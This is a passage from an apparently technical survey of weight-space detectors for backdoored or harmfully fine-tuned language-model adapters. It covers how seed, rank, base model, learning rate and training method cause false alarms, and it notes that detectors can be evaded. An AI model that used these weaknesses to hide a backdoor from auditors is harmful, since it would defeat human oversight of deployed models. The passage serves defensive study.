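Moving a similar distance in a random direction can ruin an adapter. Grävinghoff and colleagues added random noise to the entries of A and B in adapters from a collection of 64,974, all rank-1 and each trained to teach an image generator one face. With noise of half a standard deviation, computed over the whole collection, the faces were mostly recognisable. At three quarters of a standard deviation, most had collapsed into texture, and at one, only noise remained. This scale differs from the one used for the distances above, but noise at three quarters of a standard deviation is presumably smaller than the gap between two well-trained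 adapters with different seeds.

A detector that measures a suspect adapter's distance from known clean ones would therefore treat a harmless change of seed as a huge departure. It could also treat adapters as related when their training data have little in common, because two people who use the same default seed and otherwise matching setups can start from the same A. Prasanth K used the seed 42, a popular default, as did Moutselos and Maglogiannis.

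The same caution applies to cosines. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes training separate adapters for three ways of doing multiplication and using the cosine between their flattened deltas as a sign of how distinct the strategies are. A low cosine is evidence of distinct strategies only if the adapters started from the same A matrix, because different seeds can produce a low cosine even when the strategy is the same.

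Singular values are much more stable, since a new seed changes which directions the adapter uses but has little effect on their strength. Xie and Alanwar retrained two rank-256 adapters with two further seeds each. The strength at which an adapter's directions became visible in the full weights varied between seeds by about one step of their measuring grid, or roughly 20%. Moutselos and Maglogiannis found that total norms differed by a few percent between training sets, and in some cases by about as much between seeds. An auditor comparing adapters from different people should therefore use norms and singular values, not entry-by-entry distances. These measurements don't show how much a new seed changes a trained detector's score.

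### Adapters and full fine-tuning on the same task

Full fine-tuning and LoRA can perform equally well while changing the weights in very different ways. Ying and colleagues tried both on the brain-scan task. Full fine-tuning changed 20.25 billion weights, while the adapters had 8.9 million. With the simpler of two output stages, the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity was 0.323 for full fine-tuning and 0.326 for LoRA. With the other output stage, the correlations were 0.330 and 0.331. Brain recordings are scarce, which favours the method with fewer weights to train. In earlier work on harder tasks, such as generating code, LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning.

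The difference in rank follows from the method, because a rank-16 adapter cannot change more than 16 directions per matrix, while Altaf's full fine-tunes needed hundreds to hold 90% of their energy. If two directions hold 90% of an adapter's energy, the stronger one holds at least 45%, so its singular value is at least 67% of the delta's norm. In Altaf's full instruction tunes, the strongest direction held 4% to 8% of the energy, so its singular value was 20% to 29% of the norm. At equal norm, such an adapter's largest singular value is therefore two to three times that of a full instruction tune, a difference that a comparison of norms alone would miss.

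That push can put a new direction among the strongest in the fine-tuned matrix. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call it an intruder dimension. They compute the cosine between each of the ten strongest directions of the fine-tuned matrix and every direction of the base matrix. A direction is an intruder if its highest cosine is below a chosen limit.

The test covered Llama-2-7B models trained on code or mathematics, LLaMA-7B models trained on instructions, and RoBERTa models trained on six classification tasks. Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder, even with limits as generous as 0.6 to 0.9. In the Llama-2-7B models, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256. They disappeared at rank 2,048, where the adapter can spread its change almost as widely as full fine-tuning. Four variants of LoRA also produced intruders, and changing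 the seed made no difference. The number of intruders grew with the size of the training set before levelling off.

Intruder dimensions make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strength of these dimensions after training, the models recovered much of this ability and lost very little on the new task. But honest training produces them, so a detector that treats a new dominant direction as evidence of tampering would flag ordinary LoRA models.

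### What a merged adapter looks like

If an uploader has merged an adapter into the base weights, what an auditor can see depends on whether the base is available.

Subtracting the base weights from the merged weights gives ΔW, with the scale factor already applied. This doesn't recover A, B, *r* or α, because doubling B and halving A gives the same product, but none of the measures depends on them. A merged adapter shows up as a sharp drop in ΔW's singular values after the first *r*, which rounding can blur, and as exact zeros throughout the matrices that the trainer didn't change. Rounding can also remove small changes to the larger weights, so a merged file may contain only part of a weak adapter, and what remains is no longer low-rank.

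Without the base model, the auditor can only look for unusually strong directions in the full matrix, and an adapter's direction may be too weak to stand out. Ahnouch and Elaachak give the standard result for a large square matrix of random noise, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2. Adding a single direction of strength *c* leaves that value at 2 if *c* is at most 1, which is half the noise's largest singular value. Above that, the largest singular value rises to *c* + 1/*c*, so a direction of strength 1.5 gives 2.17.

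Xie and Alanwar replaced the noise with the singular values of real weight matrices and calculated a critical strength for each layer. An intruder should appear when α/r times the largest singular value of BA exceeds this threshold. They tested this on 9,840 adapted matrices from 18 adapters. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of the matrices, but guessing each adapter's median threshold did as well. The formula also separated matrices with intruders from those without, with an average AUC of 0.89, which is better evidence for it.

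The share of matrices with an intruder depended heavily on the base model. With rank-256 adapters, it was 0% for OLMo-2-7B, 8% to 17% for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 91% for Mistral-7B. An auditor with only the merged weights might find signs of the adapter in almost every matrix of a Mistral model and in none of an OLMo model's. A strong direction also doesn't prove that an adapter was used, because base models have strong directions too. In one type of attention matrix in OLMo-2, the largest singular value is 3.7 times the edge of the main group.

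Merged adapters also need a separate reference population from full fine-tunes. In the 896 by 896 query matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-16 delta can have a stable rank of at most 1.8% of the maximum, even if all 16 directions are equally strong. Altaf's honest full instruction tune averaged 3.2% in the same matrices. A lower limit learned from full fine-tunes could therefore flag every merged rank-16 adapter for that model, whatever its training data.

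## Comparing layers and directions across honest fine-tunes

A norm for the whole model, or a stable rank averaged over all its matrices, doesn't show which matrices changed most. A model with 28 layers and seven matrices in each has 196 deltas, and an ordinary total can hide one matrix that moved far more than usual. Measuring each matrix separately helps only if the auditor also knows how much the change varies between matrices in honest fine-tunes.

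### Drawing a layer profile

A layer profile lists the relative norm of each type of matrix in each layer, divided by the median of that entry across clean fine-tunes of the same base. A value of 1 means that the matrix moved as far as it typically does in a clean fine-tune. Here is a made-up example.

| Matrix | Clean median | Suspect model | Ratio | Ratio divided by the model's median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
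| Layer 0, query | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Layer 0, gate | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Layer 1, query | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Layer 1, gate | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Layer 2, query | 0.6% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The two gate matrices moved by almost the same amount, 2.8% and 3.0%, and only comparison with the clean median shows that the one in layer 1 moved unusually far. Most of the suspect's matrices moved twice as far as the clean median, which a higher learning rate or a longer run would explain. Dividing each ratio by the model's median ratio, here 2.0, removes that overall difference and keeps the differences between matrices. It also hides a delta that is too large everywhere, so an auditor should keep both columns.

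### Honest reasons for an uneven profile

Many trainers leave parts of a model unchanged. Altaf and Khilar both froze the embedding matrix in all their own fine-tunes. Khilar did so because a trigger would be easiest to see there and the test was meant for the other weights. *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024), a paper on averaging fine-tuned image models, mentions two more extreme methods. BitFit trains only the bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output, and linear probing trains only the final classifier. Both leave every attention matrix unchanged. Altaf also cites Hartford and colleagues, who use noise statistics of the weights to choose which layers to train.

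Some other recipes train every layer but lower the learning rate layer by layer towards the input. If each layer of a 28-layer model has 0.9 times the rate of the layer above, the bottom layer's rate is about 6% of the top layer's. The distance a layer's weights move is roughly proportional to its learning rate, so the top layer would move about 17 times as far as the bottom one.

An adapter changes only the matrices that its trainer chose. Rounding to bf16 can also flatten parts of a profile, because it removes more of a small change where the weights are large.

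An exactly zero delta is therefore no sign of tampering.

The zeros appear only if the auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's. Khilar's test subtracts a clean fine-tune's weights instead. If the suspect's trainer froze a layer, the result for that layer is the clean fine-tune's own change with its sign reversed, which looks like an ordinary delta. The test's score is meaningless wherever the suspect is identical to the base, so the test leaves those places out.

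### Differences between types of matrix

Some matrices move further than others during fine-tuning, even when they all have the same settings. Lelle (2026) measured this in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, using adapters that teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack a model's instructions. The four clean adapters had rank 16 and α = 16, differed only in their seeds, and covered seven types of matrix in all 28 layers. Four of the types are in attention and three are in the feed-forward block, where the gate and up matrices widen the signal and the down matrix returns it to its normal width.

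The table gives the per-entry norm in those adapters. The last two columns come from Altaf's full instruction tunes and show how many times lower the stable rank is than that of noise.

| Matrix | Change per weight, in millionths (Lelle, adapters) | Compared with query | Times below noise, Qwen2.5-0.5B (Altaf, full) | Times below noise, SmolLM2-360M (Altaf, full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 164 | 1.0 | 7.9 | 15 |
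| Key | 164 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Value | 171 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 13 |
| Output | 180 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25 |
| Gate | 285 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 18 |
| Up | 222 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 19 |
| Down | 165 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 14 |

The gate matrix changed about 1.7 times as much per weight as the query matrix. That ratio could be different if the changes were measured relative to the base weights, which may differ in size between the two matrices. In Lelle's backdoored adapters, the average norm was higher than in the clean ones by 0.4% for value matrices and 2.9% for gate matrices. Those differences are much smaller than the gap between gate and query matrices in honest fine-tunes, so a detector has to compare each matrix only with others of the same type.

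The per-entry norm varied more between layers than between matrix types. Lelle calculated its standard deviation over all 196 matrices in an adapter, which was 102 to 105 millionths for the clean adapters. The seven type averages in the table have a standard deviation of about 42 millionths, which accounts for only about a sixth of the variance, so most of it must come from differences between layers. Lelle uses the standard deviation over all the matrices to detect backdoors, but an honest adapter that covers only some of the matrices would also change it.

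Concentration depends much less on depth than on matrix type. In Altaf's instruction tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average stable rank was between 0.091 and 0.103 in every quarter of the network, while the averages for the seven matrix types differed by up to a factor of eight. The pattern by type also changes with the base model. Compared with noise, the value matrices were the least concentrated on Qwen, and the key matrices were the least concentrated on SmolLM2. The output matrices were the most concentrated on SmolLM2 but fairly ordinary on Qwen. A profile of clean fine-tunes from one base model is therefore a poor standard for judging fine-tunes of another, even when the recipe is the same.

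### How stable a profile is

Profiles can be very stable within one recipe. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, a model that matches images with text, 50 times on ImageNet photos. They changed only the random seed, which set the order of the images and the random alterations made to them. In each layer, the norm of the delta was nearly the same for every model, and the angle between deltas was nearly the same for every pair of models. The distance from each model to the average of all 50 was 13.133, with a standard deviation of 0.004. They found the same regularity in smaller groups of fine-tunes with other architectures, optimisers and datasets, though each comparison again varied only the seed.

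The size of the matrices explains much of this. A layer's norm combines a very large number of weights, so their random differences mostly average out. When Jang and colleagues compared single filters, which are rows of a matrix, the angles varied much more. A profile should therefore go no finer than whole matrices, because single rows would produce many harmless outliers.

Language models are not always so regular. The band of clean norms that Khilar found around the median (see the section on size) was about eight times as wide on Qwen2.5-0.5B as on SmolLM2-360M. Khilar measured the norms at two sites in each of five early layers. One site combines the layer's query, key and value matrices, and the other combines its gate and up matrices. The Qwen models learned the task poorly, answering 57% of the questions correctly compared with about 88% for SmolLM2. Uneven learning may have widened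 their band, but this has not been established. All these clean models learned the same small question-answering task, so the bands are not evidence of how much norms vary under other recipes.

These bands come from a handful of models, and Khilar points out that each extra clean model can only widen them. Suppose an auditor has *n* clean fine-tunes and tests one more from the same recipe. At any matrix, the new model's value is equally likely to rank anywhere among the *n* + 1, so the chance that it is the lowest or the highest is 2/(*n* + 1). With five clean models this is one in three. Over 196 matrices, an ordinary fine-tune would fall outside the band about 65 times on average, so a few matrices outside such a band are no reason for suspicion.

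### Measuring the overlap of directions

Two deltas with the same profile can still change the weights in different directions. Comparing their strongest directions one by one is unreliable because directions of similar strength easily swap order or mix from one run to the next, so Altaf compares groups of directions instead.

For each matrix, Altaf takes the 16 strongest directions on the output side, meaning the patterns that the delta writes, from each of two updates. Placing them in the columns of U_A and U_B, the overlap is

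‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖² / 16

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm. It is the average share of each direction in one group that lies within the space of the other. A small example uses two directions in three-dimensional space. If one update writes along the x and y axes and the other along x and z, they share one direction out of two, and the overlap is 0.5. Identical groups give 1, even if the order of the directions differs.

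Even two random sets of 16 directions overlap by 16/*m* on average in a matrix with *m* outputs. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this is 0.125 for the key and value matrices, which have 128 outputs, 0.018 for matrices with 896 outputs, and 0.003 for the gate and up matrices, which have 4,864. The average over the seven matrix types is 0.04, but an auditor who looks at a single matrix needs the value for that matrix's shape.

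| Pair of full fine-tunes (Altaf) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, new seed and sample | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, new seed and sample | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Python code, new seed and sample | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Python code, short run and long run | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
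| Wikipedia and the same articles with shuffled words | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| DPO, new seed and sample | 0.28 | not run |
| DPO and DPO with half the labels swapped | 0.27 | not run |
| Random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 |

On Qwen, the directions from two runs overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32 when the runs used the same kind of data and by 0.20 to 0.22 when they used different data, both far above chance. The data mattered more on SmolLM2, where changing the text left only a quarter to two fifths as much overlap as changing the seed. Lengthening the code run changed the directions less than using a new seed and sample did.

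How much two fine-tunes overlap seems to depend more on their training text than on what the model successfully learns. The DPO control with swapped labels overlapped with the normal run almost as much as a second normal run did, though the control used the same prompts and answers as the normal run. On SmolLM2, training on Wikipedia text also overlapped more with training on a scrambled version of it than with training on code, presumably because the original and scrambled text use the same words.

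These figures cover only 16 directions per matrix and don't show what those directions do. On the input side, Altaf found the same ordering but less overlap between runs on different data. The method suits full fine-tunes better than adapters, whose input directions depend mostly on the random seed.

### The part that comes from the base model

The results of Jang and colleagues suggest a way to split a delta into a common part and an individual part. Suppose every delta in a large group has norm *l* and every pair has the same cosine *c*. Their average then has norm *l*√*c*, and each delta is that average plus a remainder at right angles to it. The average, which is the common part, accounts for a share *c* of each delta's squared norm.

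The two decision models by Khan and colleagues that differed only in their seed give a rough example. If both moved equally far from the base, the distance between them implies a cosine of 0.42 to 0.46 between their weight changes, so a little under half of the squared change was common to both runs. Both runs used the same data, so this common part reflects the task as well as the base model.

Altaf's runs on different data separate the two better. After subtracting the overlap expected by chance, the average overlap between runs on different kinds of text is about two thirds of the overlap between seeds on Qwen and about a quarter on SmolLM2. That much of the overlap doesn't depend on whether a model is learning instructions, encyclopedia articles or Python.

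Training itself makes such a common part likely. The gradient from an input *x* to a matrix is an error signal multiplied by *x*, so each training step can only change how the matrix responds to inputs that reached it. Early in fine-tuning, the base model determines most of what those inputs look like, whatever the text. Altaf mentions a related explanation, that gradients concentrate in a few directions, but didn't test it. The runs also shared an optimiser and a learning rate, which may account for some of the overlap.

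Khilar found the same effect by ranking tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, the test multiplies the vector that represents it at a given layer of the base model by the delta and measures the length of the result. A longer result means the fine-tune changed the model's response to that token more. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78, so one model's scores predict about 61% of the variation in the other's.

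Some of that agreement has simpler causes. A token with a longer vector gets a longer result from almost any matrix, and if both measurements used the same clean fine-tune as their reference, that would also make them agree. The correlation is still high enough to make a raw ranking misleading, because a token near the top may be there in every fine-tune of that base, including those whose trainers never gave it special treatment.

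Part of every weight delta therefore seems to come from the base model and not from the new task, though the size of that part varies between bases. Two models can have similar strongest directions without sharing an author, data or a backdoor. An auditor can estimate the common part from clean fine-tunes of the same base and remove it.

Removing it doesn't make scores comparable across layers. Khilar measured each token's score in standard deviations above the clean-model average, then recorded the highest value a clean model reached at each site. These maximums ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 across a wider set of layers. For the processing matrices, they averaged 9.3 in layers 0 to 8 and 3.3 in layers 10 to 20. Two clean models could also differ by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0 at the same site. A score of 9 would therefore be unremarkable in an early layer but very unusual in a later one.

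## Testing a detector on honest fine-tunes from other recipes

A detector is most likely to misclassify honest models trained with recipes missing from its reference population, but most published tests leave out such models. Researchers usually train all their clean models the same way, fit the detector on some of them and count the false alarms among the rest. This mostly measures the effect of the random seed and the data sample. A few tests changed the rank, the base model or the learning rate, and each of these changes made at least one threshold unreliable.

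### Perfect scores within one recipe

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a more varied set of clean models than most to test their detector, which uses twenty numbers per adapter. For each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), they trained 400 clean adapters for calibration, 50 on each of eight datasets. The datasets cover general instructions, arithmetic, science questions, reading comprehension, factual questions, code and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers set the threshold using a random fifth of the calibration adapters, about 80 clean and 20 backdoored. The detector flagged none of the 50 clean test adapters for each base model, which were trained with new seeds but on four of the same eight datasets.

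One detector can therefore accept honest adapters for several tasks, at least when its calibration set includes those tasks. The paper doesn't report a test on an unfamiliar task, which could be done with the same adapters by leaving one dataset out of the fitting and counting the alarms on its 50 adapters. Even within the recipe, zero alarms among 50 adapters is compatible with a false-alarm rate of several percent.

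The clean models may also have been less like public adapters than the list of datasets suggests. The paper calls layer 21 "the finetuned layer", which suggests that each adapter changed only that layer's attention matrices. Adapters in the other studies discussed here change every layer. When training can change the whole model, less of the change may end up in layer 21, and the twenty numbers could shift even without a backdoor. The paper lists the triggers of the backdoored adapters but not their training tasks. If those tasks differed from the clean ones, some of the separation between clean and backdoored adapters may come from the task.

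*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports a weaker result. On 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, its detector had 97% accuracy and a false positive rate under 2%. If both figures cover all 500 adapters, it made about 15 errors, at most seven of them false alarms.

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network that learns its own features. Its input is the complete deltas of the query and value matrices in every layer. With Llama-2-7B as the base, this makes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers per adapter. The first stage compresses them, and further layers classify the adapter as clean or backdoored. Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters for such networks, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

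| What they varied (Sun and colleagues) | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four attacks on each of two text-classification datasets | 98.3% to 100% |
| Five methods of training an adapter | 98.0% to 100% |
| Seven base models | 98.3% to 100% |
| Six choices of which attention matrices to adapt | 100% |

These accuracies come from training and testing on adapters made by the same process. The method reached 100% on Llama-3-8B after being refitted to that model, which is not evidence that a detector fitted to Llama-2-7B would accept honest Llama-3-8B adapters. Accuracy also combines false alarms with missed backdoors, so 98% accuracy on a half-clean test set is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0% to 4%.

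Sun and colleagues also say that a trained detector works on unfamiliar attacks, adapter methods and ranks without retraining. Adapter methods and ranks matter most for honest uploaders. But they don't list new base models, and the network expects matrices of a fixed size.

### A change of rank or base model

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried other ranks and layers, but they measured how separable the clean and backdoored adapters were, not how many false alarms a fixed detector raised. For each combination of rank and layer, they averaged four measures of the difference between the two groups, each rescaled so that the worst combination got 0 and the best got 1. At rank 16, the average was 0.27 in layer 3, 0.07 in layer 9, 0.79 in layer 21 and 0.74 in layer 27. In layer 21, it was 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32.

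A detector fitted to rank-8 or rank-32 adapters would probably work in the late layers. We can't tell from the scores how the rank-16 detector would classify an honest adapter of another rank. It might misclassify one, because two of its features have limits that depend on the rank. The entropy of the singular values can't exceed the natural logarithm of the rank, which is 2.08 at rank 8, 2.77 at rank 16 and 3.47 at rank 32. The strongest direction's share can't fall below one divided by the rank. Real adapters stay well away from these limits, so changing the rank may shift the features only slightly, but nobody has counted the false alarms it would cause.

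Lelle tested a threshold at other ranks. The statistic is the standard deviation of the per-entry norm over all the matrices that an adapter changes. It is high when training changes some matrices much more than others. This statistic was the best of 19 candidates, and Lelle set the threshold at its highest value among the clean rank-16 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives the statistic in millionths, with the number of adapters in brackets.

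| Adapters (Lelle) | Clean | Backdoored | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 8 | 77.5 to 81.3 (3) | 82.9 to 85.5 (3) | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 16 | 102.4 to 105.2 (4) | 106.2 to 111.9 (30) | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 32 | 125.5 to 128.1 (3) | 130.4 to 134.3 (3) | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rank 16 | 57.8 to 63.2 (4) | 57.3 to 64.2 (19) | 0.645 |

On the smaller model, the statistic completely separates backdoored from clean adapters within each rank, but the margin is thin. At rank 16, the lowest backdoored value is 1.0 above the highest clean one, while the four clean adapters span 2.8. By these figures, the margin is about a third of the clean spread, although Lelle describes it as about ten times the spread.

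The rank-16 threshold of 105.2 fails at ranks 8 and 32. At rank 32 it flags all three clean adapters, and at rank 8 it flags nothing, so it misses the three backdoored ones. Lelle recommends reading the rank from the adapter's settings file and using a threshold calibrated for that rank.

The direction of the error may depend on whether the statistic includes the scaling factor α/r. Lelle apparently leaves it out and computes the statistic from the product BA alone. Since only the rank varied, α presumably stayed at 16, which makes the factor 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32. With the factor included, the clean values would be about 155 to 163 at rank 8 and 63 to 64 at rank 32. The same threshold would then flag every honest rank-8 adapter and no rank-32 adapter at all.

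In the test on Qwen2.5-7B, Lelle changed only the size of the base model and kept the rank, data and number of steps the same. The old threshold would flag nothing, because every value is far below it. A new threshold doesn't help, because the clean and backdoored ranges overlap almost completely. The best of the 19 candidates had an AUC of 0.697, and it caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters when its threshold was set high enough to flag none of the four clean ones.

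The seed explains much of this failure. Adapters with seed 1 scored between 57.3 and 60.0 whether they were clean or backdoored, and those with seed 42 scored between 62.3 and 64.2. The clean adapter with seed 42 scored higher than every backdoored adapter with seed 1, so an auditor whose clean models all used seed 1 would have flagged it. Poisoning raised the statistic by an average of 4.6 on the 1.5B model, where the standard deviation among clean adapters was 1.1, but by only 0.53 on the 7B model, where the standard deviation was 2.1.

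The pattern was different in another model family. On Llama-3.2-1B, the standard deviation of the norms had an AUC of 0.556, while their mean had an AUC of 1.000. The comparison used only three clean and three backdoored adapters, and a statistic unrelated to backdoors would perfectly separate two groups of three by chance one time in ten. Lelle examined many related statistics, so a few perfect scores are weak evidence, and Lelle makes no strong claim for them.

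Other detectors also depend heavily on the base model. In the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the most informative feature was different for each of the three base models. Kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme entries dominate the delta, had an AUC of 0.979 on its own on Llama but only 0.831 on Qwen and 0.786 on Gemma. When they compared five averaged features over 2,104 adapters, the base model mattered more than whether an adapter had a backdoor. Adapters for the same base model had an average cosine of 0.322, and those for different base models had an average of −0.154.

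Khilar cites the TrojAI programme, which similarly found that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

Lelle's preferred alternative runs the adapter on prompts with various prefixes and gives a high score when one prefix changes the answers far more than the others do. At a threshold of 0.025, it correctly cleared the one clean adapter tested on Qwen2.5-7B and the one tested on Llama. But in a later experiment with a different trigger and four extra prefixes, a clean Qwen2.5-1.5B adapter scored 0.031, which would be a false alarm by this score alone. So running the model doesn't remove the problem of setting a threshold from a few clean adapters.

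### A change of learning rate, and a remedy

Khilar's token test needs no backdoored examples. It subtracts a clean reference fine-tune from the suspect, then scores each token by how far it lies above the average for pairs of clean models. The suspect's score is the highest token score at any of the early-layer sites the test reads. The threshold is the highest score among clean models that Khilar kept out of both the average and the reference.

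Within one recipe, the detector flagged every backdoored model and no clean one. Khilar then tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Two of the six clean models in this test, both trained at the lower rate, exceeded the threshold, at 1.05 and 1.06 times its value.

A smaller change probably looks more suspicious because the deltas of all fine-tunes of one base share a common part. When two ordinary clean models differ only in seed and data sample, subtracting one delta from the other removes most of that part. If the suspect's delta is only a quarter as large, most of the reference's common part remains. Khilar gives essentially this explanation for frozen layers.

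For example, suppose an ordinary fine-tune changes the response to some token by 4 units in a direction common to all fine-tunes and by 1 unit in a direction of its own. Suppose also that the suspect's own direction is perpendicular to the reference's.

| Suspect, all clean | Common part left after subtraction | Own parts combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual learning rate | 0 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
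| A quarter of the rate | 3 | 1.03 | 3.2 |
| Twice the rate | 4 | 2.24 | 4.6 |

The calculation assumes the delta is proportional to the learning rate, which was approximately true in the experiments on size. The expected value for this token, based on the clean average, is about 1.4, so the other two models look unusual even though they learned nothing special about it.

The remedy is to rescale the suspect's delta at each site before subtracting the reference:

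rescaled ΔW = ΔW × (median norm of clean deltas at this site / norm of ΔW)

In the example, this returns all three totals to 1.4. In Khilar's test, it reduced false alarms from two of six to none, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the run of 50 suspects. The score of one model trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

Rescaling removes only differences in size, so it cannot help if another recipe changes the weights in different directions. It also discards the layer profile, because every site ends up with a typical clean norm. A very small delta needs particular care, because multiplying it by four also multiplies its rounding noise by four. Khilar's models avoided this problem because they kept their weights in 32 bits.

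A similar-looking remedy made the detector worse. Because some sites give high scores even for clean models, Khilar tried dividing each site's score by the highest value that a clean model reached there. The method then identified the trigger in only three of eight ordinary backdoored models, down from all eight. The trigger was easiest to see at the sites with the highest clean scores, so the division weakened the trigger's signal along with the clean scores. The divisor was also unreliable because it varied from one clean model to the next.

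Khilar has some evidence that the reference models needn't be trained on the same task as the suspect model. In one experiment, the average came from clean models trained on an unrelated task, and the method still found the trigger in all six designs. This doesn't show how many honest models trained on other tasks would raise an alarm. The thresholds also rest on few models, and the one for Qwen2.5-0.5B rests on a single held-out clean model. An attacker who knows the statistic may be able to evade it.

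### A change of training method

Many honest fine-tuners use preference tuning, so a detector should be able to tell it apart from tampering. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, shows how easily an experiment can confuse the two. Paul used the same kind of detector, a logistic regression on features of each layer's delta, to look for harmful training in general rather than backdoors.

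All the adapters were for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The ten healthy ones came from supervised fine-tuning on good answers. In the main experiment, 14 others came from DPO on reversed preferences, which trained eight toward harmful answers and six toward unhelpful ones. The classifier separated the healthy adapters from the altered ones perfectly, but the test set had only 11 adapters, with two to five of each kind.

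Every healthy adapter came from supervised fine-tuning, and every DPO adapter had a bad objective. A classifier that had only learned to recognise DPO would also score perfectly, and it would flag every honest DPO adapter on a hub. The experiment included no honest DPO adapters to test for this.

The scores of the unhelpful adapters make this worry more concrete. On a test of harmful requests, healthy adapters complied 11.2% of the time on average, those trained to prefer harmful answers 26.6%, and those trained to prefer unhelpful ones 15.3%. The classifier scored both kinds of DPO adapter near 0.999 and the healthy ones near 0.001. Paul points out that a test of harmful requests doesn't measure unhelpfulness, which is a fair explanation for the small rise in compliance among the unhelpful adapters. But we would also expect the two kinds of DPO adapter to get similar scores if the classifier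 were responding mainly to the training method.

Some of the separation between the DPO and healthy adapters could also come from their seeds. The DPO adapters all used seed 42, while the healthy ones used various seeds. A seed affects which directions an adapter uses, and the classifier relied most on how closely an adapter's strongest output directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. These direction features had about 30 times the average weight of the size features.

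Rescaling would probably not prevent false alarms of this kind. In an earlier pilot, Paul found that after 600 steps the DPO adapters' norms and rank measures were within 4% of the healthy average, but the classifier still told the groups apart by their patterns across layers.

Paul tested the classifier on adapters made by activation steering, a method absent from its training set. Activation steering finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with a behaviour and writes it into the adapter without training. The classifier, trained on healthy and DPO adapters, rated every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter (an AUC of 0.00), which is a complete miss rather than a false alarm. The steering adapters also produced incoherent text at every strength, so the result may come from a failed construction method more than from a general difference between methods.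 Paul concludes that a detector needs separate calibration for each training method.

The adapter methods in Sun and colleagues' collection don't fill this gap. They are LoRA and four variants, which differ in how they store, scale or update an adapter. None of them replaces supervised learning with preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Which changes still need testing

Experiments have linked false alarms on honest models to a higher adapter rank and a lower learning rate. In Lelle's 7B experiment, changing only the seed would have caused false alarms for some choices of clean models. The results above don't include false-alarm counts for several other ordinary training changes, but measurements of honest fine-tunes suggest that these changes would shift some of the same statistics.

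| Change of recipe | Reason to expect a different score |
|---|---|
| Honest DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning | Altaf's DPO update was more concentrated than the instruction tuning before it |
| Honest reinforcement learning | Released models have many unchanged weights after it |
| More training steps, or continued pretraining | The norm grows with the number of steps, and the code updates became less concentrated |
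| A task or type of text missing from the calibration set | On SmolLM2, the type of text changed both the stable rank and the directions |
| Adapting other matrices | Lelle's gate matrices changed 1.7 times as much per weight as the query matrices, so leaving them out would change the spread |
| Full fine-tuning instead of an adapter | The change can spread over far more directions |

Sun and colleagues trained and tested a separate detector for each choice of adapted matrices, so their experiment doesn't show whether a detector trained on one choice works on another. Lelle used only one task and lists the choice of matrices and the length of training as untested.

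An auditor with clean models from several recipes can test these changes directly. The auditor leaves out every model from one recipe, sets the threshold on the rest, counts the alarms among the models left out, and repeats this for each recipe. Randomly splitting the pooled models would hide the problem, because each recipe would then appear on both sides of the split.

Some of these changes are easier to correct for than others. The settings file of a published adapter lists its rank, α and adapted matrices, so an auditor can choose clean models with the same settings. An unusual learning rate or training length often changes the norm, and rescaling may correct for that. An auditor can't identify the preference method or the training data from the settings file or the norm, and model cards often omit them, so the reference population has to include honest models trained with a range of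 methods and data.

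## Setting a threshold and counting the false alarms on a hub

A reference population drawn at random from uploads would consist mostly of models made with the most common recipes. To cover the others, an auditor can list the recipes that honest uploaders are likely to use for each base model and collect a set number of clean models for each recipe. Ten recipes with 99 models each make 990 models for a single base. Nobody has surveyed how common each recipe is on a hub, so the sample can't match the hub's proportions, but recording each model's recipe lets the auditor reweight the results later. Uploads from one account often come from the same script and add little new information, so one or two models per uploader are enough.

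### Knowing that a reference model is clean

An auditor can be surest that comparison models are clean by training them in-house on known data. *CBD* (2023), a backdoor detector for classifiers, trains comparison models, called shadow models, on clean data that the auditor holds. But these models cover only the training recipes that the auditor thought of. Public uploads are more varied, though they are only presumed clean.

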